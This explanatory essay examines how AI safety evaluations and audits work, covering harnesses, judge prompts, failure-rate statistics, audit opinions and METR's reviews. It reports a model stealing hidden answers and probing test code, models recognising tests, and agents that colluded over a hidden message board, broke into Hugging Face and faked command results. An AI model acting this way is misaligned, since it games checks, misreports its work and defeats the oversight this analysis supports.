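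A precise definition does not solve the problem by itself. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a tester who defines an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. The test would be perfectly repeatable but would fail the last of the five conditions for a settled standard.

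Researchers can use statistics to check whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. If several benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which researchers call convergent validity. The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for unrelated abilities, which they call discriminant validity. Hacking tests that only ranked models by general intelligence would fail the second check. Neither check shows how scores relate to actual break-ins, so a regulator would still need evidence from outside the tests.

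### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, using better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. If the tester does this badly, a dangerous model looks harmless. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, because someone with better software or more computing power may get more out of the same model. A safety certificate needs an upper bound on what the model can do, which such a result does not provide.

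A model's test results can vary considerably with the number of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, that it is allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. In a separate analysis, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had larger token budgets.

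Longer tasks need much more computing. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A tester who stops every attempt at 10 million tokens will therefore cut off the long tasks, which probably matter most for a serious attack.

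The right budget for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's capabilities during testing, depends on the attacker. A teenager with a subscription can spend far less than an intelligence agency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews developers' published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their most capable models. One framework commits the developer to match its elicitation to the resources of plausible attackers. The reviewers approved of this but wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have, and how much computing it would use for extra training. Without those figures, two auditors could examine very different tests and both find that the developer kept its commitment.

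Outside testers also run short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but got four business days. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A clean result after four days is weaker evidence than one after 20, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

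### The software around the model

Testers usually run a model inside a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its task, keeps its notes and connects it to tools. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

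The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model has to write down any information it will use later. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI had already argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

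Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with features its developer designed. But if a law put extra restrictions on any model that scored above 80%, whether they applied to Astra would depend on the harness. A cautious regulator would probably choose the adapter, because it better reflects what a capable user could get from the model. The press has confused the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses.

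ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, not safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) looked for similar effects in safety scores. It tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations in total.

Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than Gringras's preset margin of two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, and it usually lost the multiple-choice options when it split the question. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options, which changed the measured score by about 5 points on the bias benchmark and about 20 on sycophancy. He scored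 the two formats differently, so these gaps reflect both the format and the scoring method and do not mean that the models became safer.

The pooled figures also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company could not safely rely on a result from another company's model, even if both used the same scaffold. Gringras built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

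He also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. With an interval this wide, a regulator who based a release decision on such a score would not know how reliable it was. The result does not prove that combined scores are worthless, since the interval includes quite good values.

### Deciding which answers are harmful

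A benchmark can produce thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model, called a judge, to label each one harmful or harmless. The wording of the judge's instructions affects the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One judge used them to assess six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, producing 28,812 judgments.

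DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's instructions, although the model's answers never changed. With a pass mark of at most 20% harmful answers, the model would pass under three versions and fail under nine. Most of the variation came from simple rewording. Telling the judge to examine each claim separately or to act as an expert mattered less.

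Some results were much steadier. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 ranked worst under every version. The rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by 4.3 points for chemical and biological ones. But 4.3 points is still large relative to the average rate of harmful answers in that category, which was only 5.5%. Zhang did not compare the judgments with human labels, so her study shows that the versions disagree but not which is best.

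*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels, and reports that several common judges performed only slightly better than chance on answers produced by adversarial attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample probably contains more difficult cases than a normal test would. Still, attacks plausibly make judges less accurate, because attacks often produce strange text and developers validate their judges on more ordinary answers.

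Other studies find smaller but still important errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. In *MUSE* (2026), two judges read the same 190 conversation turns under the same instructions. One found that the models had fully complied with the harmful request in 12.1% of them, and the other in 4.7%.

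### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring can be disputed even when nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

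GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under other rules. The last column below compares the results with a hypothetical limit of 24 hours, above which a developer could not release a model.

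| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Result against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass, but the interval includes the limit |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail, but the interval includes the limit |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Fail |

Each treatment has a reasonable argument for it. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the programming, so METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring software skill. But a model that breaks into its test environment has shown some hacking skill, which matters if the worry is cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* makes the same point about the lost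 data.

Even if everyone agreed to count cheating as failure, the 11.3-hour estimate would not be enough to rule out a horizon well above the 24-hour limit, because the interval runs up to 40 hours. Testing more long tasks would narrow the interval, but it would not settle how to count cheating, which depends on what the limit is for.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be sound expert judgment, but METR reached it without a pass mark that another tester could apply. Like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the time horizon measures capability, not how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cause harm in use.

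### Where the limit comes from

No calculation like the one for the boiler wall shows how many hours of software work, or how many steps of a simulated attack, make a model too dangerous to release. Developers have set numerical limits anyway. These are useful as warnings but harder to use as pass marks, because once a model exceeds a limit, experts may reasonably decide that the limit was wrong.

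Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an example of a model whose test results did not settle a safety decision. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the LessWrong forum criticizing Anthropic's report on the model, describes a test of autonomous research ability with a threshold of a 100-fold speedup. One experimental scaffold achieved a 427-fold speedup. By the post's account, Anthropic then based its decision about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule out the risk.

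The people who work with a model every day may know more about its research ability than a single benchmark can show, but an outside auditor would have trouble checking that knowledge. Employees might disagree with each other, and they all work for the company whose release of the model depends on their assessment.

### What clean tests imply about rare failures

Suppose that these disputes are over. Everyone accepts the tasks, the harness and the scoring, and the model passes every test. How rare can its failures be? If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent samples of real use, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

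(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

A system that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean up to 30,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to show this. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses, a tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure. At an illustrative $1 per test, that would cost $3 million, and tests that require an agent to work for hours would cost far more.

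The model in the earlier example refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. If those tests were independent, its ten failures give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on its failure rate. The bound is also higher when the judge misses failures. If the judge detects only half of them, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

The tests also have to be independent, and the prompts in many test lists are not. A tester might write 20 harmful requests and have a model reword each one 50 times. If the system treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the tester has 20 independent tests rather than 1,000, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

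### Attackers, new uses and new versions

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future uses resemble the tests, but attackers look for cases the tests missed. Repeated attempts also add up, as they did with the toxic-chemical filter. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Some standard attacks try up to 10,000 variations of a single request, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. An attacker who finds a working method can also publish it, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may then be close to 100%.

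Ordinary customers can also invalidate a test result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks when it gets more powerful tools or reaches different users. A company might test a chatbot that can only write text, then connect it to the software that controls the company's servers. The earlier tests did not cover what the chatbot would do with that control, so they cannot put a limit on the new risk, however many were run.

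A new version of the model raises the same problem. In Anthropic's tests, earlier Claude models refused around 60% of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic had worked towards that change, but behavior can also change when nobody intends it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from a fictional scenario that were not in its prompt. The final version did this much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing to target it.

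A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Anyone who wants to rely on it for a later version needs to repeat the tests or show that the changes do not affect the result. Rerunning a list of 1,000 prompts after every update is practical, but repeating weeks of expert attacks is not. Companies also sometimes update the models they host without telling users.

### Models that recognise tests

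A language model may behave safely only while it is being tested, because models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined.

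A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not act on its conclusion. The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they did not say so. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a model acts on its suspicion, it could behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

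Running more tests of the same kind does not help if the model recognises every one as a test. Even a million clean results would show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. Testers can make their tests more realistic or monitor real use, but they still have to show that the model did not detect the testing or monitoring.

### Properties that testers can measure repeatably

People who work on evaluations still see some value in testing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, doubts that we can infer much from results beyond the settings of the test. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

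Narrow properties with countable outcomes are the best candidates for repeatable tests. In its simulated network attack, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Another laboratory with the same simulation, harness and token limit should get similar averages if it runs enough attempts. Questions with one correct answer are also suitable. Bean and colleagues consider a well-known set of school mathematics problems a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but a less clearly valid measure of logical reasoning.

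Sometimes a tester can show that a disputed choice makes little difference. The Decoder reports that every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, stopped improving within the standard computing budget, so a larger budget would probably not change those scores. A tester could similarly run several versions of a judge's instructions and certify a refusal rate only if the model passes under all of them. GPT-4.1 would have met a 6% limit on harmful answers under every version Zhang tried.

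Limits enforced by ordinary software are even easier to check. If a customer service agent can pay refunds only through a program that rejects anything above $100, the tester can examine the program and try amounts on either side of the limit. As long as the agent has no other way to pay, the result does not depend on how the model interprets a clever request. It holds until someone changes the program or the agent's access.

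Tests can also establish danger more firmly than safety. If a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack even once, under conditions that the tester has recorded, it can do so under those conditions, even if a hundred attempts by other testers fail. But a hundred failed attempts don't establish that the model can't complete the attack, because a single success could still show that it can.

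## What an auditor can sign without a settled standard

Even without a pass mark for safety, an auditor can sign a narrower statement. The auditor can carry out a list of steps and report the results, confirm a claim the developer has published, or check whether the developer followed its own rules. The auditor can also examine the developer's controls, apply criteria the auditor has written, or give an expert opinion on the developer's argument that its model is safe enough.

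An invented case shows how these six statements differ. A developer's framework permits the release of a model only if the model refuses at least 95% of 1,000 prompts. The developer's staff wrote the prompts, which all ask for help with serious crimes. The developer releases version 4.1 and announces on its website that the model "refused more than 95% of harmful prompts in our internal test". An outside auditor then runs the same prompts and counts 962 refusals, or 96.2%. The case ignores sampling error, although it matters for such a figure.

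### Findings from agreed-upon procedures

For agreed-upon procedures, the client and the auditor settle a list of steps in advance, and the auditor reports the result of each one. Here the auditor needs the 1,000 prompts, access to version 4.1 and a rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. The auditor submits each prompt once, applies the rule and signs a finding:

"We submitted the 1,000 prompts in Appendix A to version 4.1 on 3 March and counted 962 refusals under the rule in Appendix B."

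The auditor can report this finding without a pass mark because it gives no opinion on whether 962 is enough. It is useful mainly to readers who already have their own minimum, such as an insurer that covers only models with a refusal rate of at least 98%.

The client also helps choose the steps, so it can leave out any that it expects to go badly. If the model refuses these requests in English but answers them in Zulu, testing only English prompts will produce an accurate finding that misses the problem. The auditor can't make up for this by calling the refusal rate "robust" or "adequate", because the listed steps don't support that opinion.

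### Accuracy of a published claim

An auditor can also give an opinion on whether a claim the developer has published is true. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, and their example is a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

The auditor starts with the exact wording of the claim, the company's test records and the model. Besides rerunning the prompts, the auditor checks whether the company ran the test several times and published only the best result, and whether customers get the version that it tested. If all is well, the auditor can sign:

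"In our opinion, the company's statement that version 4.1 refused more than 95% of harmful prompts in its internal test is correct in all material respects."

Small changes to the claim would make the auditor's job harder. If the website had given the rate as 97%, the auditor would have to decide whether an error of 0.8 percentage points was material. If the website had left out the words "in our internal test", the claim would cover every harmful request a user might send, and 1,000 prompts from the company's staff could not support it. The auditor would then have to decline to confirm the claim or ask for a narrower one.

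Readers learn from the opinion that the company reported its test honestly, but not whether a 95% refusal rate protects anyone. The company also decides which claims to publish.

### Compliance with the developer's own framework

According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to having an outsider check whether they followed theirs. The paper calls this check a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

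The reviewer needs the framework and evidence of what the company did. Organisation charts and board minutes show who was supposed to approve the release of version 4.1, and an approval email shows whether that person did. Interviews might bring out something that no document records, for instance that engineers removed 40 awkward prompts the week before the test. To measure the 96.2%, the reviewer also needs access to the model. The resulting opinion might read:

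"In our opinion, the company complied with the release requirement in section 3 of its framework when it released version 4.1."

The opinion does not cover whether 95% was a sensible requirement. The invented framework is also unusually easy to check because it contains a number. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's framework saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic complies with that line whether or not it asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with conditions that require a company to consult experts. Until companies do this, a reviewer must either report that compliance is impossible to determine or decide what the words mean, which comes close to writing new criteria.

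Few firms have all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and they rate specialist evaluation organisations the other way round. They suggest combining the two.

### Controls, as in SOC 2

SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of the controls at a company that provides a service, such as data storage. The AICPA writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own controls, and the accountant assesses them against the criteria the company has chosen. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. According to the trade-publication article *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (State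 of AI, 2026), the accounting firm is subject to peer review, and the buyer receives a report listing any exceptions the accountant found.

An auditor could examine a developer's release process in much the same way, although the AICPA did not write its criteria for refusal rates. The first step is to turn a general aim into testable controls. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the aim is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter.

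For the invented developer, the controls might be that engineers run the 1,000 prompts on every new version, that a manager from outside the product team signs the result, and that the release software blocks any version without a signature. The auditor examines this design, picks a sample of the year's releases and looks for a test result and signature for each. The auditor also tries to release an unsigned version. If the controls hold up, the opinion might be:

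"In our opinion, the controls over model release were suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June."

This opinion may stay useful for longer than a refusal rate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that assurance about a model goes out of date quickly, as attackers find new methods and developers change the model, while assurance about governance lasts longer. The same release process might cover ten versions of a model, whereas the 96.2% figure applies to one. But if the release threshold is poor, a developer that follows the process well will still release every model that meets it.

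In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside assurance of frontier developers extended to compliance with their safety frameworks.

### Criteria the auditor wrote

An auditor who thinks 95% is too low can set a different limit, as auditors of large online platforms in the EU had to do. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to have this freedom too, so that they do more than confirm results on tests the company chose.

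The auditor here might publish a criterion of 99%, explain the reasons for it, run the 1,000 prompts and sign:

"Version 4.1 did not meet our criterion of 99% refusals. It refused 96.2% of the prompts."

The developer no longer sets its own pass mark, which is an improvement, but the auditor has no better evidence than the developer about how refusal rates relate to harm. A second auditor could defend a limit of 96% and pass the same model, and a developer choosing between the two would have reason to hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Until auditors share a limit, readers learn only how the model compares with one firm's view of what is enough.

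### An expert's view of a risk report

A developer can also argue for safety without relying on a single threshold. Its risk report might say that version 4.1 adds little to what criminals can already find, that it refuses most requests for help, and that monitoring catches many of the rest. An outside expert reads the report and the confidential evidence behind it, asks for missing data and considers how well the evidence supports each step. The expert might then sign:

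"We agree that the risk of serious harm from version 4.1 is low, mainly because it adds little to published sources. The refusal test is weak evidence, because the company's own staff wrote every prompt."

Of the six statements, only this one directly addresses how dangerous the model is. It is also the hardest to repeat, because another expert could read the same evidence and disagree, with no rule to settle the matter. Readers therefore have to judge the expert's reasoning as well as the conclusion.

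### Lowering the threshold to 80%

Suppose the developer then lowers the release threshold in its framework from 95% to 80%. Version 4.1 refuses 96.2% of the 1,000 prompts, so the auditor can still sign that the company "complied with its framework". A few months later the company releases version 4.2, which refuses only 81.2%. The auditor can sign the same statement, even though version 4.2 answers 188 requests for help with serious crimes, about five times as many as version 4.1.

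| Type of statement | Version 4.1: 962 refusals, 95% threshold | Version 4.2: 812 refusals, 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We counted 962 refusals" | "We counted 812 refusals" |
| Published claim of "more than 95%" | Correct | Incorrect, so the company would have to change the claim |
| Own framework | "The company complied with its framework" | "The company complied with its framework" |
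| Controls | "The controls operated effectively" | "The controls operated effectively" |
| Auditor's criterion of 99% | Not met, at 96.2% | Not met, at 81.2% |
| Expert's view | Risk is low, but the refusal test is weak evidence | The expert may no longer agree that the risk is low |

Neither the opinion on compliance nor the opinion on controls shows the change, because both compare the company's conduct with rules that the company can rewrite. The count of refusals does show it, even though the auditor expresses no opinion in that statement.

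### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues include several of these statements in their proposal for frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders with confidential access would check developers' claims and practices. The standards for these audits could be laws, industry practice or the developer's own policies. They acknowledge that auditing requires a "meaningful set of safety and security standards" but do not supply one. Their main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

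They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the rest. The hypothetical developer might sell version 4.1 to the public while its researchers use a copy without safeguards, or change a filter the day after the audit. The higher levels are meant to rule out more of these wrong impressions.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Resistance to deception | Rough cost |
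|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with the option to switch off some filters; some internal documents and interviews | Auditors mostly trust the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, and staff from several departments | Auditors can catch cherry-picked results but may miss sophisticated fraud or hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
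| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Auditors can catch most concealment but may miss collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Auditors can catch deliberate deception by a well-funded company, except by entirely new methods | Several million dollars a year |

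The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 might be possible by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

For version 4.1, an AAL-1 auditor would run the prompts through the API, get 96.2%, and mostly take the company's word that customers use the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the tested model with the one in use and repeat some of the company's tests. An AAL-3 auditor could look for the prompts in the training data, since a model trained on them might do well on the test and badly elsewhere. An AAL-4 auditor would also check whether the company had tampered with the logs.

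All four auditors might report 96.2%. The AAL-4 auditor would have much better grounds for believing the figure, but the model would be no safer. If the AAL-4 auditor measured 81.2% for version 4.2, readers would have excellent evidence that the safeguard was weak. Brundage and colleagues give mostly favourable example findings because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

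### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the right conditions, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human supervision. State of AI reports that in one test, Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and combined them to take control of the host computer.

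OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, ran the evaluation and announced Astra's classification. ISO calls this a first-party declaration. It fits none of the six types above because no outside auditor has publicly confirmed it. State of AI objects that buyers would never accept a SOC 2 report a company issued to itself. With SOC 2, an outside body writes the criteria, an independent firm applies them, someone checks that firm's work, and the buyer gets a report, but Astra's classification has none of these features.

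Comparing the Critical classification to a SOC 2 report is fair for the procedure but less fair for the incentives. A clean SOC 2 report helps the company, while the Critical classification is a warning that leads OpenAI to restrict who can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI might enjoy the publicity for a powerful model, but it has less reason to exaggerate the danger than to exaggerate how well it has controlled that danger.

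An outside check would therefore be more useful for OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. State of AI gives Astra's refusal rate for dangerous cyber requests as 91.5%. That rate would fail the invented developer's first threshold and pass its second, although the prompts differ. A buyer has no outside standard for judging which threshold is closer to the right one for such a model. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as it released Astra, so a later auditor might have to check the company against different rules.

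### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published reports arguing that particular models pose low risk, and METR's reviews of several of them are examples of an expert's view. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) addresses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions of its own accord that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible.

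METR read an unredacted copy of the report and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions. It then used a scale it had devised to rate the main claims on the clarity of the evidence, the strength of the reasoning and whether it agreed. On that scale, a "significant issue" creates meaningful doubt about a claim without changing the report's key conclusion, and a "critical issue" would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion.

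METR agreed with Anthropic and found no critical issues, but it did find significant ones in the company's reasoning. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. It also criticised Anthropic for relying on the survey of 16 employees to show the limits of the model's abilities.

METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but an auditor who had to decide before release would not have had it.

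METR (2026) separated the evidence from the conclusion more sharply in its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models could automate research and development. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A one-line statement that METR agreed with the report would have left all this out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the findings do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

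Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to a draft of METR's review, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the first review, so that readers can see the problems it originally found.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the sabotage review. METR reports that it reworded only one minor point because of Anthropic's checks, and that it wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. Still, readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher review to be published.

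Brundage and colleagues class METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR employees contributed to their paper, so this classification is not entirely independent. Not every risk report gets an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one and had not used it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report.

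### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to hide it.

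Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained command results that agents had faked.

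The investigation partly resembles agreed-upon procedures, since OpenAI and METR fixed the questions in advance and there was no pass mark. But METR chose its own methods and drew conclusions that an accountant reporting on agreed steps would leave out. One was that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. That question was outside the agreed scope, as were the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI also set the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later breach of its own systems and similar message boards that agents had used in training since May.

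To check its evidence within these limits, METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the actions that had produced them, and concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them, and those agents missed some of the fakery. The investigators also could not run the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require access to every model that took part and the ability to search the training data for similar behavior.

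OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

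| Document | Who set the criteria | Opinion | Closest type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's Critical classification | OpenAI | OpenAI's own, with no public confirmation by an outside auditor | None; it is a company declaration |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR devised the rating scale, and Anthropic chose the claims | METR agreed with the main conclusions and criticised the reasoning | Expert's view of a risk report |
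| Hugging Face investigation | There were no criteria; METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions | Findings and inferences, but no opinion on safeguards | Agreed-upon procedures, with more judgment |

### Are audits against a company's own framework empty?

None of these three is an audit of whether a developer followed its own framework. Critics might say such an audit would add little, because a company can write a rule it knows it will pass, hire an auditor to confirm that it passed, and advertise the result. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can become "box-ticking exercises" when commitments are vague enough to fit almost any behavior. The prospect of an audit could even make frameworks worse, because a company that expects one has a reason to write "may" instead of "will", or 80% instead of 95%.

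Companies can break their own rules, and outsiders usually cannot tell. If the auditor had measured 94.1% for version 4.1, the company would have violated its own framework by releasing the model. Customers and regulators would want to know that, even if nobody could prove that 95% was the right threshold. An audit against the company's own framework would be useful in this case because the company has already told the public what it considers acceptable.

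An audit may also change how a company's employees behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior managers. The effect may be weaker at an AI developer where employees own shares and want a release to go ahead. Homewood and colleagues also warn that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation or losing high pay.

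These audits could plausibly lead to better standards, but that is less certain. An auditor who tries to check a vague promise finds out which words need a definition, and Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list those words. If several companies published such reviews, a standards committee could compare their thresholds and ask why one developer requires 95% and another 80%. State of AI points out that somebody had to write the SOC 2 criteria too, and argues that assessors and accreditation followed once buyers stopped trusting sellers' own claims.

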